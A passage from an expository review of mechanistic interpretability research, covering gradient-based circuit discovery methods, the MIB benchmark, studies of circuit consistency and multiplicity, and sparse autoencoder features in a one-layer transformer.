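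Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) needs only one backward pass, like EAP. It replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its parts. For example, GPT-2's neurons multiply their input x by a factor that depends on x. An ordinary gradient includes the effect of x on that factor, while RelP treats the factor as a constant. RelP also treats attention weights and the scaling in normalisation layers as constants. In the example above, min(z, 1) at z = 3 equals z × 1/3. Holding the 1/3 constant gives a change of (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which is correct. But if the corrupted value were 2, the rule would give −1/3, while the true change would be 0. RelP worked well on IOI, where its scores for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with those from real patching, compared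 with 0.006 for the ordinary gradient.

### A common benchmark

Each of these studies used its own tasks and scores, so their results are hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to provide a common test. Its circuit track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark uses only combinations of model and task in which the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

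Researchers submit an importance score for every node or edge. The benchmark turns these into circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and measures each circuit's faithfulness with everything else patched. It then summarises the curve of faithfulness against size in two ways:

- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

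CPR and CMD can rank methods differently because faithfulness can exceed 1. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at every size, its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0. If another method's circuits have a faithfulness of 2 at every size, they favour the right answer twice as strongly as the model does. That method has a better CPR, 2, but a worse CMD, 1. CMD is the better measure when the goal is to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

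Both metrics have critics. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components that oppose the right answer, because including them pulls a small circuit's faithfulness below 1. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) object in *Matryoshka Attribution* that, in CPR, a very high score at one circuit size can hide a low score at another. They also note that large circuits dominate the area. Even a random ranking earns about 0.25 from circuits containing more than half of the model, because faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit includes everything.

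*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2025 public competition based on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. One team combined three gradient-based methods with a learned mask over edges. Another recalculated the EAP-IG scores on many resamples of the training prompts and removed edges whose scores kept changing sign. These are some results on the private test set, with CPR before the slash and CMD after it.

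| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| EAP-IG without unstable edges | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Combination of four methods | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |

The two numbers in a cell must describe different circuits, because a curve that averages 1.85 cannot also be within 0.03 of 1 on average. Keeping only the edges that help the right answer raises CPR, while keeping important edges whether they help or hurt it lowers CMD. CMD on IOI has little room left to improve, but other cases are harder. On Llama's multiple-choice questions, removing unstable edges gave a CMD of 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 for plain EAP.

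*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which was not in the competition, on the benchmark's five Llama tasks. Compared with the methods in the original MIB paper, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two.

As of September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) led the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a ranking of components by gradient descent instead of estimating a patch's effect from gradients. Every component has a trainable score. At each training step, the method picks a random circuit size *k* and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*. As in Subnetwork Probing, these weights blend normal and corrupted activations. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the logit difference. Because *k* varies during training, researchers can take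 a circuit of any size from the same ranking.

An average of 5.6 also means the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that counts how often the right answer beats the alternative and gives small circuits more weight. On that measure, MAttr scored higher than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly lower for others.

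### Backups that hide the main component

Like patching, most of the gradient methods can underrate important components when they score them one at a time. A component may be responsible for most of a behavior and still get a low score because others compensate when it is removed. In the IOI circuit, for example, backup name movers take over when the main name movers stop working. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023.

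Philosophers have a standard example of this problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. Holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle resolves the puzzle, because the bottle would then survive without Suzy's throw.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this idea to language models. When they patch a component, they can also hold later components, which they call witnesses, at their clean values. Suppose a main head contributes 1.0 to the logit difference, and its backup contributes 0 while the main head works but 0.9 when it fails. Patching the main head alone lowers the logit difference by only 0.1. If the backup is a witness, it stays at 0, and the same patch lowers the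 logit difference by 1.0.

In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, averaging scores over different choices of witnesses reverses the ranking of the main and backup name movers. The backup name movers ranked higher when scored alone (0.74 to 0.14), but the main name movers ranked higher after averaging (1.16 to 0.60).

Trying every combination of components and witnesses would take far too long, so JuntaLearner learns which sets are worth testing. It works on attention heads as follows.

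1. Give every head a trainable number, starting at 0.
2. Draw several sets of *k* heads by adding random noise to the numbers and taking the *k* largest.
3. For each set, choose witnesses at random from the heads further along. The researcher decides whether to pin none, half or all of them.
4. Patch the whole set with corrupted values and measure how far the logit difference falls.
5. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent so that sets that cause a larger fall become more likely.
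6. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. For GPT-2 Small, the default sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
7. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded during training.

Large sets reveal the effects of heads that matter only together, such as a main head and its backup. Smaller sets then help separate the useful heads from those that happened to be drawn with them. A head is either in the set or out of it, so the choice has no gradient, and the method uses the gradient of a smooth version instead.

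### How JuntaLearner performed

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with five tasks each: IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction, and tracking which object is in which box. Besides faithfulness, they measured the effect of patching only the circuit. "Kill" is the loss of performance as a share of the loss from patching every head. "Net" subtracts the average damage to the model's other tasks from "Kill", so it is low for a circuit full of heads that the model also needs for other tasks.

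The table gives averages over the 15 combinations. A method scores higher if its small circuits already do well. "Signed" rankings put the heads that help the right answer first, instead of the heads with the largest effect in either direction.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
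| Patching each head alone, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| EAP-IG, unsigned | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The tuned version has an advantage because the team tried 24 to 76 settings for each combination and picked the best using the score the table reports. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scores clearly higher than the gradient methods on average, but almost the same as patching each head alone.

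The results differ by model. On GPT-2 Small, JuntaLearner, single-head patching and signed EAP were within a few hundredths of one another on nearly every task. On Llama, JuntaLearner beat every other method on all three measures with the five tasks pooled. On Qwen3, signed EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. It tended to choose the same heads for different tasks, so removing them damaged the other tasks more than the one under study.

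JuntaLearner is also faster than patching heads one by one on the largest model, Llama. On Llama's slowest task, training took 14 to 16 minutes, while patching all 1,024 heads took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, training took two to eight times as long as patching every head.

Witnesses contributed less to these results than the IOI example suggests, and none of the three default settings pins any. Pinning all the available witnesses lowered every score on GPT-2 Small and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved the net score but lowered the kill and faithfulness scores. Testing sets of heads helped more consistently. Starting with large sets and shrinking them beat training on single heads in all three models, probably because a set that contains both a main head and its backup already reveals their joint effect without pinning.

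Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared one untuned run of JuntaLearner with MAttr's published circuits on MIB. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceeded the full model's performance. This was not the only reason, since MAttr's faithfulness also rose earlier as circuits grew. JuntaLearner had a much better CMD, averaging about 0.24 compared with 0.92 for MAttr. The two methods also have different training goals. MAttr patches everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself, as the kill test does.

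### Reusing one search for many behaviours

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. In MechRL, Khadka used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good decisions, to develop a search that carries over from one behaviour to another. The program starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest in GPT-2 Small and decides which to cut and when to stop. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls if the circuit's output differs too much from the model's.

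After training on 12 behaviours, MechRL found circuits for seven new ones without further training. For the six with known components, it recovered 42 of the 44 that earlier studies had named. This is a fairly easy test, because the circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges and the model has only 156 heads and MLP blocks. Each search took about 2,500 runs of the model, fewer than ACDC needs, but the initial training took about 600,000. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours in the comparison. For gendered pronouns, its circuit had 67 edges, while MechRL's had 390 even after extra training on that behaviour.

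## Do discovered circuits hold across prompts and differ between tasks?

The methods described so far combine many prompts into one circuit per behaviour and usually judge it by its faithfulness. A faithful circuit can still describe a task poorly, because the model might use different parts on different prompts or need the same parts for almost everything it does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests for both problems.

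### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 (4 billion). Each task had 1,000 prompts for finding circuits and 200 more for testing them.

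For each prompt, they scored every attention head and MLP block using either EAP-IG or RelP, and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit contains the components that appear in at least half of the 1,000 prompt circuits. They then repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons as the units. The models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

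The study relies on four measures:

- **Reuse** is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 70 components and 56 of them are in the task circuit, reuse for that prompt is 80%.
- **Necessity** compares zero-ablating the task circuit with zero-ablating a random set of the same size from outside it, with the same mix of heads and blocks. It is the difference between the two resulting accuracies, divided by the model's normal accuracy. If accuracy is normally 100%, and falls to 90% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, necessity is 0.6.
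- **The specificity gap** is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.
- **The Jaccard index** measures overlap. It is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
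| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts but barely task-specific. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit harmed a task about as much as ablating its own. Neuron circuits were task-specific but varied across prompts. Only about 4% of a typical prompt's neuron circuit belonged to the task circuit, yet ablating those recurring neurons still did a lot of damage. Mean ablation gave the same pattern.

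Some individual results differ from the averages. Necessity was low for Boolean logic, but the Gemma models got only 57% to 64% of those true-or-false questions right, so they had little accuracy to lose. Ablating the IOI neuron circuit did not change accuracy on IOI. RelP's average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

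MLP blocks explain much of the low specificity. The smaller Gemma models have only 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG filled nearly all 24 places in each prompt's circuit with them. Two circuits that each contained 24 of the 26 blocks would share at least 22, whatever the task. Ablating nearly every MLP block will also disrupt almost any task, so a specificity gap near zero is unsurprising.

This also makes the necessity score of 0.56 hard to interpret. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for the random control. Some of the measured necessity may therefore reflect the general damage caused by losing MLP blocks.

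To look for task-specific parts within the overlapping circuits, Li and Subramani took the components that appeared on every prompt of a task and compared tasks in pairs. Ablating the components that both tasks shared did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating components found in only one of the two circuits usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. But ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks, so a circuit of whole heads and blocks can sometimes contain a task-specific part.

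### When the method matters more than the task

EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. If one study uses EAP-IG on addition and another uses RelP on IOI, the differences between their circuits may come mostly from the methods rather than the tasks.

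The two methods agree more than chance would predict, since two random selections of a tenth of a model's components would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05. EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which widens the contrast by making its circuits more alike across tasks and less like RelP's. RelP's gradients also came only from the corrupted prompt, unlike EAP-IG's. Overlap does not measure which method better predicts the effect of real patching, and two different circuits might both be adequate.

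### Testing circuits found by hand

The IOI circuit's faithfulness varies even when the ablation method is fixed. Miller and colleagues found that it was higher on prompts that mention the correct name second than on prompts that mention it first. It also depended on whether they averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 70%, but averaging the two percentages, 50% and 150%, gives 100%.

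The correct circuit can depend on the ablation. In the Tracr model that computes the share of tokens that are the letter x, one edge carries only information about token positions. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching that edge changes nothing. The circuit needs the edge only under zero ablation, which erases the positions. Conmy and colleagues had compared circuits found with corrupted prompts against a reference circuit meant for zero ablation. When the reference circuit matched the ablation and all three methods selected edges, ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP each recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly.

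Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced a single faithfulness score with statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit. The team allowed anything between 40% and 60% of prompts.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores on individual prompts should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
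- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

The two Tracr circuits passed all three tests. An induction circuit from a small transformer passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. Removing about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit or half of those in the greater-than circuit had little effect on faithfulness.

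Shi and colleagues also compared the hand-found circuits with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Even a random circuit that large is likely to miss a few edges that the task needs. The hand-found circuits contain important parts of the model, but they also include unnecessary edges and leave out some task-relevant information.

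### Several circuits for one behaviour

A better search method would not identify a single circuit if several fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked for multiple circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), they found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's output perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not reliably leave a single explanation.

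The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. However, when Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so counts from single-task networks may exaggerate the problem in language models. Incompatible explanations may all be good enough for predicting or controlling a model, but they can't all describe how it works.

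Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found multiple circuits for the same task in GPT-2. They learned a mask over edges, with everything outside the circuit set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting IOI circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both scored the correct name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across the two circuits. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. Only 11 edges appeared in the circuits from all 20 searches.

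These circuits had to prefer the right name but did not have to match the rest of the model's output, so many different circuits could qualify. Chen and colleagues used another mask-learning method, Edge Pruning, and found that the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.06 when training rewarded only the right answer and 0.34 when the circuits also had to match the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Some of the variety therefore comes from the looser training requirement.

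An extreme case is a circuit with three edges that ranks the right name above the wrong one 86.7% of the time. The token vectors feed the first MLP block, the block feeds the value input of a late attention head, and the head feeds the output. That head is one of the negative name movers from the original IOI study, which normally lower the right answer's logit. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it probably attends equally to every position. It would then lower the logit of the repeated name more than that of the name that occurs once, which favours the right answer but is probably not how the full model finds it.

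Chen and colleagues conclude that discovered circuits are still meaningful but that researchers should stop calling any one of them *the* mechanism. The three-edge circuit also suggests that some circuits that pass the test may not be mechanisms the intact model uses.

Circuits can also change when researchers resample the prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran EAP-IG on 100 random resamples of the same prompts, for three tasks and three models. Pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average of 0.80. They tentatively suggest requiring at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable.

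Changing the search settings had larger effects, with overlaps as low as 0.07 in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. That figure comes from two very small circuits, with nine and six edges, that shared only one edge. Both also disagreed with the full model on about 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about how stable good circuits are. The greater-than task provides better evidence, because circuits with 10 and 28 edges shared only three, although each disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues point out that instability may come from noise in the estimates and does not prove that several circuits are equally valid.

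### Grouping prompts before the search

Different prompts for the same task may also require different circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed that the usual approach can't detect this. They extracted a single circuit from a mix of prompts for two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what box D contains.

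In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. The circuit found using a mix of prompts from both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the circuit found for each task alone scored on that task. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. A high faithfulness score therefore does not show that a circuit contains just one mechanism.

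The team then wrote variants of individual tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants by testing each variant's circuit on the other variant. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one transferred in 86, and neither did in seven. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. In an entity-binding test on Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

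Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD) therefore groups the prompts before it looks for circuits. The tested version first calculates every edge's attribution score on every prompt. For each prompt, it marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. It then compresses each prompt's pattern of marked edges to 20 numbers, clusters prompts with similar patterns, and runs an ordinary circuit search such as EAP-IG on each cluster. Researchers still choose the initial prompts, but they no longer have to assume that one circuit covers them all.

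In GPT-2 Small, DCD perfectly separated two unrelated tasks, sorting a mixture of IOI and repeated-sequence prompts into seven clusters that each contained only one task. It was less reliable at separating variants of the same task, even though Rai and colleagues gave it the number of variants. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transferred to the other variant, the clusters largely matched the variants. Circuits from those clusters showed a clear division in faithfulness in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for circuits from random groups. For the other 129 pairs, DCD was not consistently better than random grouping. Its clusters are useful starting points for finding different mechanisms, but researchers need to test each one.

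### General-purpose machinery or coarse units

Circuits for different tasks may overlap because the model reuses components, not because the circuits are wrong. Li and Subramani found 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) in all six EAP-IG task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. One of the heads sends 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text token. Another sends 74% to the body of the prompt, much of it to the digits in addition and the names in IOI. A head that finds relevant tokens could be useful for many tasks, and a correct circuit for any of them should include it.

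The evidence for this explanation is limited to the attention patterns of three heads on 16 prompts per task, and Li and Subramani did not examine what the 14 MLP blocks do. Even if the shared parts are general-purpose, sharing them does not mean two tasks use the same algorithm. In 2024, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit also served a task about coloured objects, and saw this as evidence of a common algorithm. That inference is weaker now that addition and science questions have also been found to share many components.

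Another possibility is that whole heads and blocks are too coarse to distinguish tasks. Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block but use different neurons in it. The large specificity gaps of neuron circuits support this. Rai and colleagues also found that their addition and entity-binding circuits transferred poorly, which suggests that *connections* between coarse components can be specific to a task. However, they replaced activations with values from other prompts, which preserves general processing that zero ablation would destroy.

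Smaller units did not solve the consistency problem. Li and Subramani also built circuits in Gemma-2-2B from features, the units that a sparse autoencoder learns. Average reuse was 17%, compared with 9% for neurons and more than 90% for heads and blocks. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and had roughly a tenth as many units.

The IOI results suggest why reuse was low. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own highest-scoring features made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt. A fixed list of small units would not capture this variation, even if the model followed the same procedure every time. Li and Subramani suggest that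 a circuit might instead be a "fuzzy" subgraph whose members can vary with the input.

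## Sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer: 512 neurons and 4,096 features

The features in Li and Subramani's circuits came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed in detail what an SAE can find in a language model. They studied a transformer with one attention block and one MLP block of 512 neurons, which they considered the simplest language model that nobody really understood. In the main experiment, the SAE rewrote the 512 neuron activations as 4,096 features. Bricken and colleagues list DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements among the things these features separate.

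Because the model is small, the team could train it on 100 billion tokens, far more than a model of its size would normally get, and train dozens of SAEs on it. Its only MLP block is also the last step before the logits, so each feature's effect on the output is approximately additive. In a deeper model, later layers can transform a feature's effect in complicated ways, which makes the same tests harder.

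### Why the team did not build a model with readable neurons

An SAE is meant to undo superposition after a model has been trained. The team had first tried to prevent superposition by training models in which few neurons are active at once. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, so that no concept could be a combination of several neurons, the neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture would not produce a fully readable language model, because the training loss can be lower when a neuron responds to more than one concept. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability given to the right token. For the four-concept neuron described earlier, this loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one of the four situations and about 0.7 if it fires for two.

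An SAE does not necessarily have this problem, because it trains on squared error instead of cross-entropy. Under squared error, a network can do as well with units that each represent one concept as with units that mix several, so encouraging sparsity can separate the concepts.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For each token, the SAE receives a vector **x** containing the activations of the 512 neurons. The encoder turns it into a longer vector **f**, with one activation per feature:

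**f** = ReLU( W_e (**x** − **b**_d) + **b**_e ).

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

**x̂** = W_d **f** + **b**_d.

W_e and W_d are matrices of learned weights, and **b**_e and **b**_d are learned offsets. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction in the space of neuron activations, and the columns together make up the dictionary. The rebuilt vector is therefore a weighted sum of feature directions plus a fixed baseline, **b**_d.

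Training minimises the following loss, averaged over the data:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up all the feature activations and multiplies the total by a constant λ. Every active feature adds to the penalty, so training keeps a feature at zero unless it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Each direction must have length 1. Otherwise the network could double the length of every direction and halve every activation, which would give the same reconstruction with half the penalty.

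The dictionary is larger than the layer because, if the superposition hypothesis is right, the layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Normally you can't recover 4,096 unknown numbers from 512 known ones, but you can if nearly all of the unknown numbers are zero, which is why the features have to be sparse. The team trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features.

### Three concepts in two neurons

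A small example shows what the encoder can and can't recover. Suppose that two neurons represent three concepts, whose directions have length 1 and are 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The neurons' values here are relative to the baseline, so they can be negative. If the encoder uses the same three directions as its weights and **b**_e is zero, each feature's activation is the dot product of its direction with the neurons' values, or zero if that product is negative.

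| Active concepts | Neuron values | Dot products | Feature activations | Rebuilt values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

When one concept is active, the ReLU sets the spurious negative readings to zero and the SAE rebuilds the vector exactly. When two are active, each subtracts 0.5 from the other's reading, so the SAE recovers the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and leave no trace in the neurons.

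No choice of weights would let an encoder of this form correctly identify every concept on its own and every pair, although a slower algorithm could search for the pair of directions that adds up to the observed vector. The team tried several classic dictionary learning algorithms but preferred the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information that the model itself can't use. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the model can probably extract any information that the encoder can.

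The L1 penalty adds a smaller error. For a single concept of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best reading is 0.9, even without interference.

### Eight billion activations and the dead features

To train the SAE, Bricken and colleagues ran the transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and saved the neuron activations for 250 tokens from each. They trained on about 8 billion of the resulting 10 billion vectors, using each only once. More data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

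During training, some features stopped firing, so they took up space in the dictionary and contributed nothing. The team restarted these dead features at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 out of a million. Each time, they looked for features that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps and measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 activation vectors. For each dead feature, they drew one of these vectors at random, favouring those with a high loss, and made it the feature's new direction. They also gave the feature weak encoder weights so that it would fire only slightly at first and disturb the other features as little as possible.

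In the main dictionary of 4,096 features, 168 still never fired on 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The team left both groups out of its later analysis. Rare features were a bigger problem in larger dictionaries. Templeton, Batson and Henighan wrote in a later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's website for this research, that these features took up most of the capacity of very wide SAEs. Neel Nanda, whom Bricken and colleagues invited to comment on the paper, found that more than half the features in an SAE of his own fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights, and he could not work out what they detected.

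It was also hard to tell which SAE was best. The loss alone can't settle this, because λ determines how much reconstruction matters compared with sparsity. The team tried a single measure based on information theory, but SAEs with hundreds of features active at once sometimes scored better on it than sparser ones. They instead judged SAEs by reconstruction error, how often features fired, results on toy problems with known answers, and their own impression of whether the features made sense. Because that impression guided their choices, later ratings of the features' interpretability may be higher than they would have been otherwise.

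### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues closely examined four features, one each for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols). They say they chose features that were easy to analyse. For example, a simple program can recognise Arabic letters, but a program that recognises text about fantasy games would be much harder to write.

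They first tested whether the Arabic feature fires only on Arabic script. They used a program to score each token by how much more likely it is to appear in Arabic script than in text generally. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5.

The weak activations could have several causes. The program does not count spaces and punctuation as Arabic, even within an Arabic sentence. The transformer itself may not identify the script reliably, since it is a weak model and many Arabic letters are split into two tokens. The dictionary may also be too small, so that concepts without a feature of their own weakly activate other features. Strong activations have larger effects on the output, so the feature's behaviour at high values matters more.

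The feature also misses some Arabic. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), but another Arabic feature fired on exactly those tokens. When a letter is split into two tokens, the main feature usually fires only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between its activation and the program's score was 0.74, which reflects both the false alarms and the misses.

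Next, the team tested whether the feature affects the model's output. These tests are important because the SAE learns only from neuron activations. It could have found a pattern in the text that the model never uses. The evidence came from three tests:

- **Weights.** Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's later weights gives its approximate effect on every logit. The tokens it raised most were Arabic letters and parts of Arabic letters.
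- **Ablation.** In a short Arabic passage, subtracting the feature's contribution made the Arabic tokens less likely. It made the full stop, which other scripts also use, more likely.
- **Forcing the feature on.** The team gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held the feature at the highest value they had observed. The model continued with Arabic text instead of more numbers.

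The SAE's Arabic feature does not appear to correspond to any single neuron. The team looked at the 20 passages that most strongly activated each neuron and found Arabic for only one neuron, in a single passage. The feature's direction has substantial weights on at least 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Somebody inspecting the neurons one at a time would almost certainly have missed the feature.

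Finally, the team trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, and trained an SAE on its activations. The feature in the second SAE most similar to the original Arabic script feature also responded to Arabic script, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. The other three features had close matches too.

| Feature | Correlation with the program's score | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
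|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The score for base64 is probably low because the program also counts hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F and have a separate feature.

### Ratings by a person and by Claude

Four hand-picked features are weak evidence about the other 4,092, so Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated a fairer sample of 162 features and neurons without being told which were which. He interpreted each one and scored the interpretation out of 14, based on his confidence in it, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens the unit made more likely.

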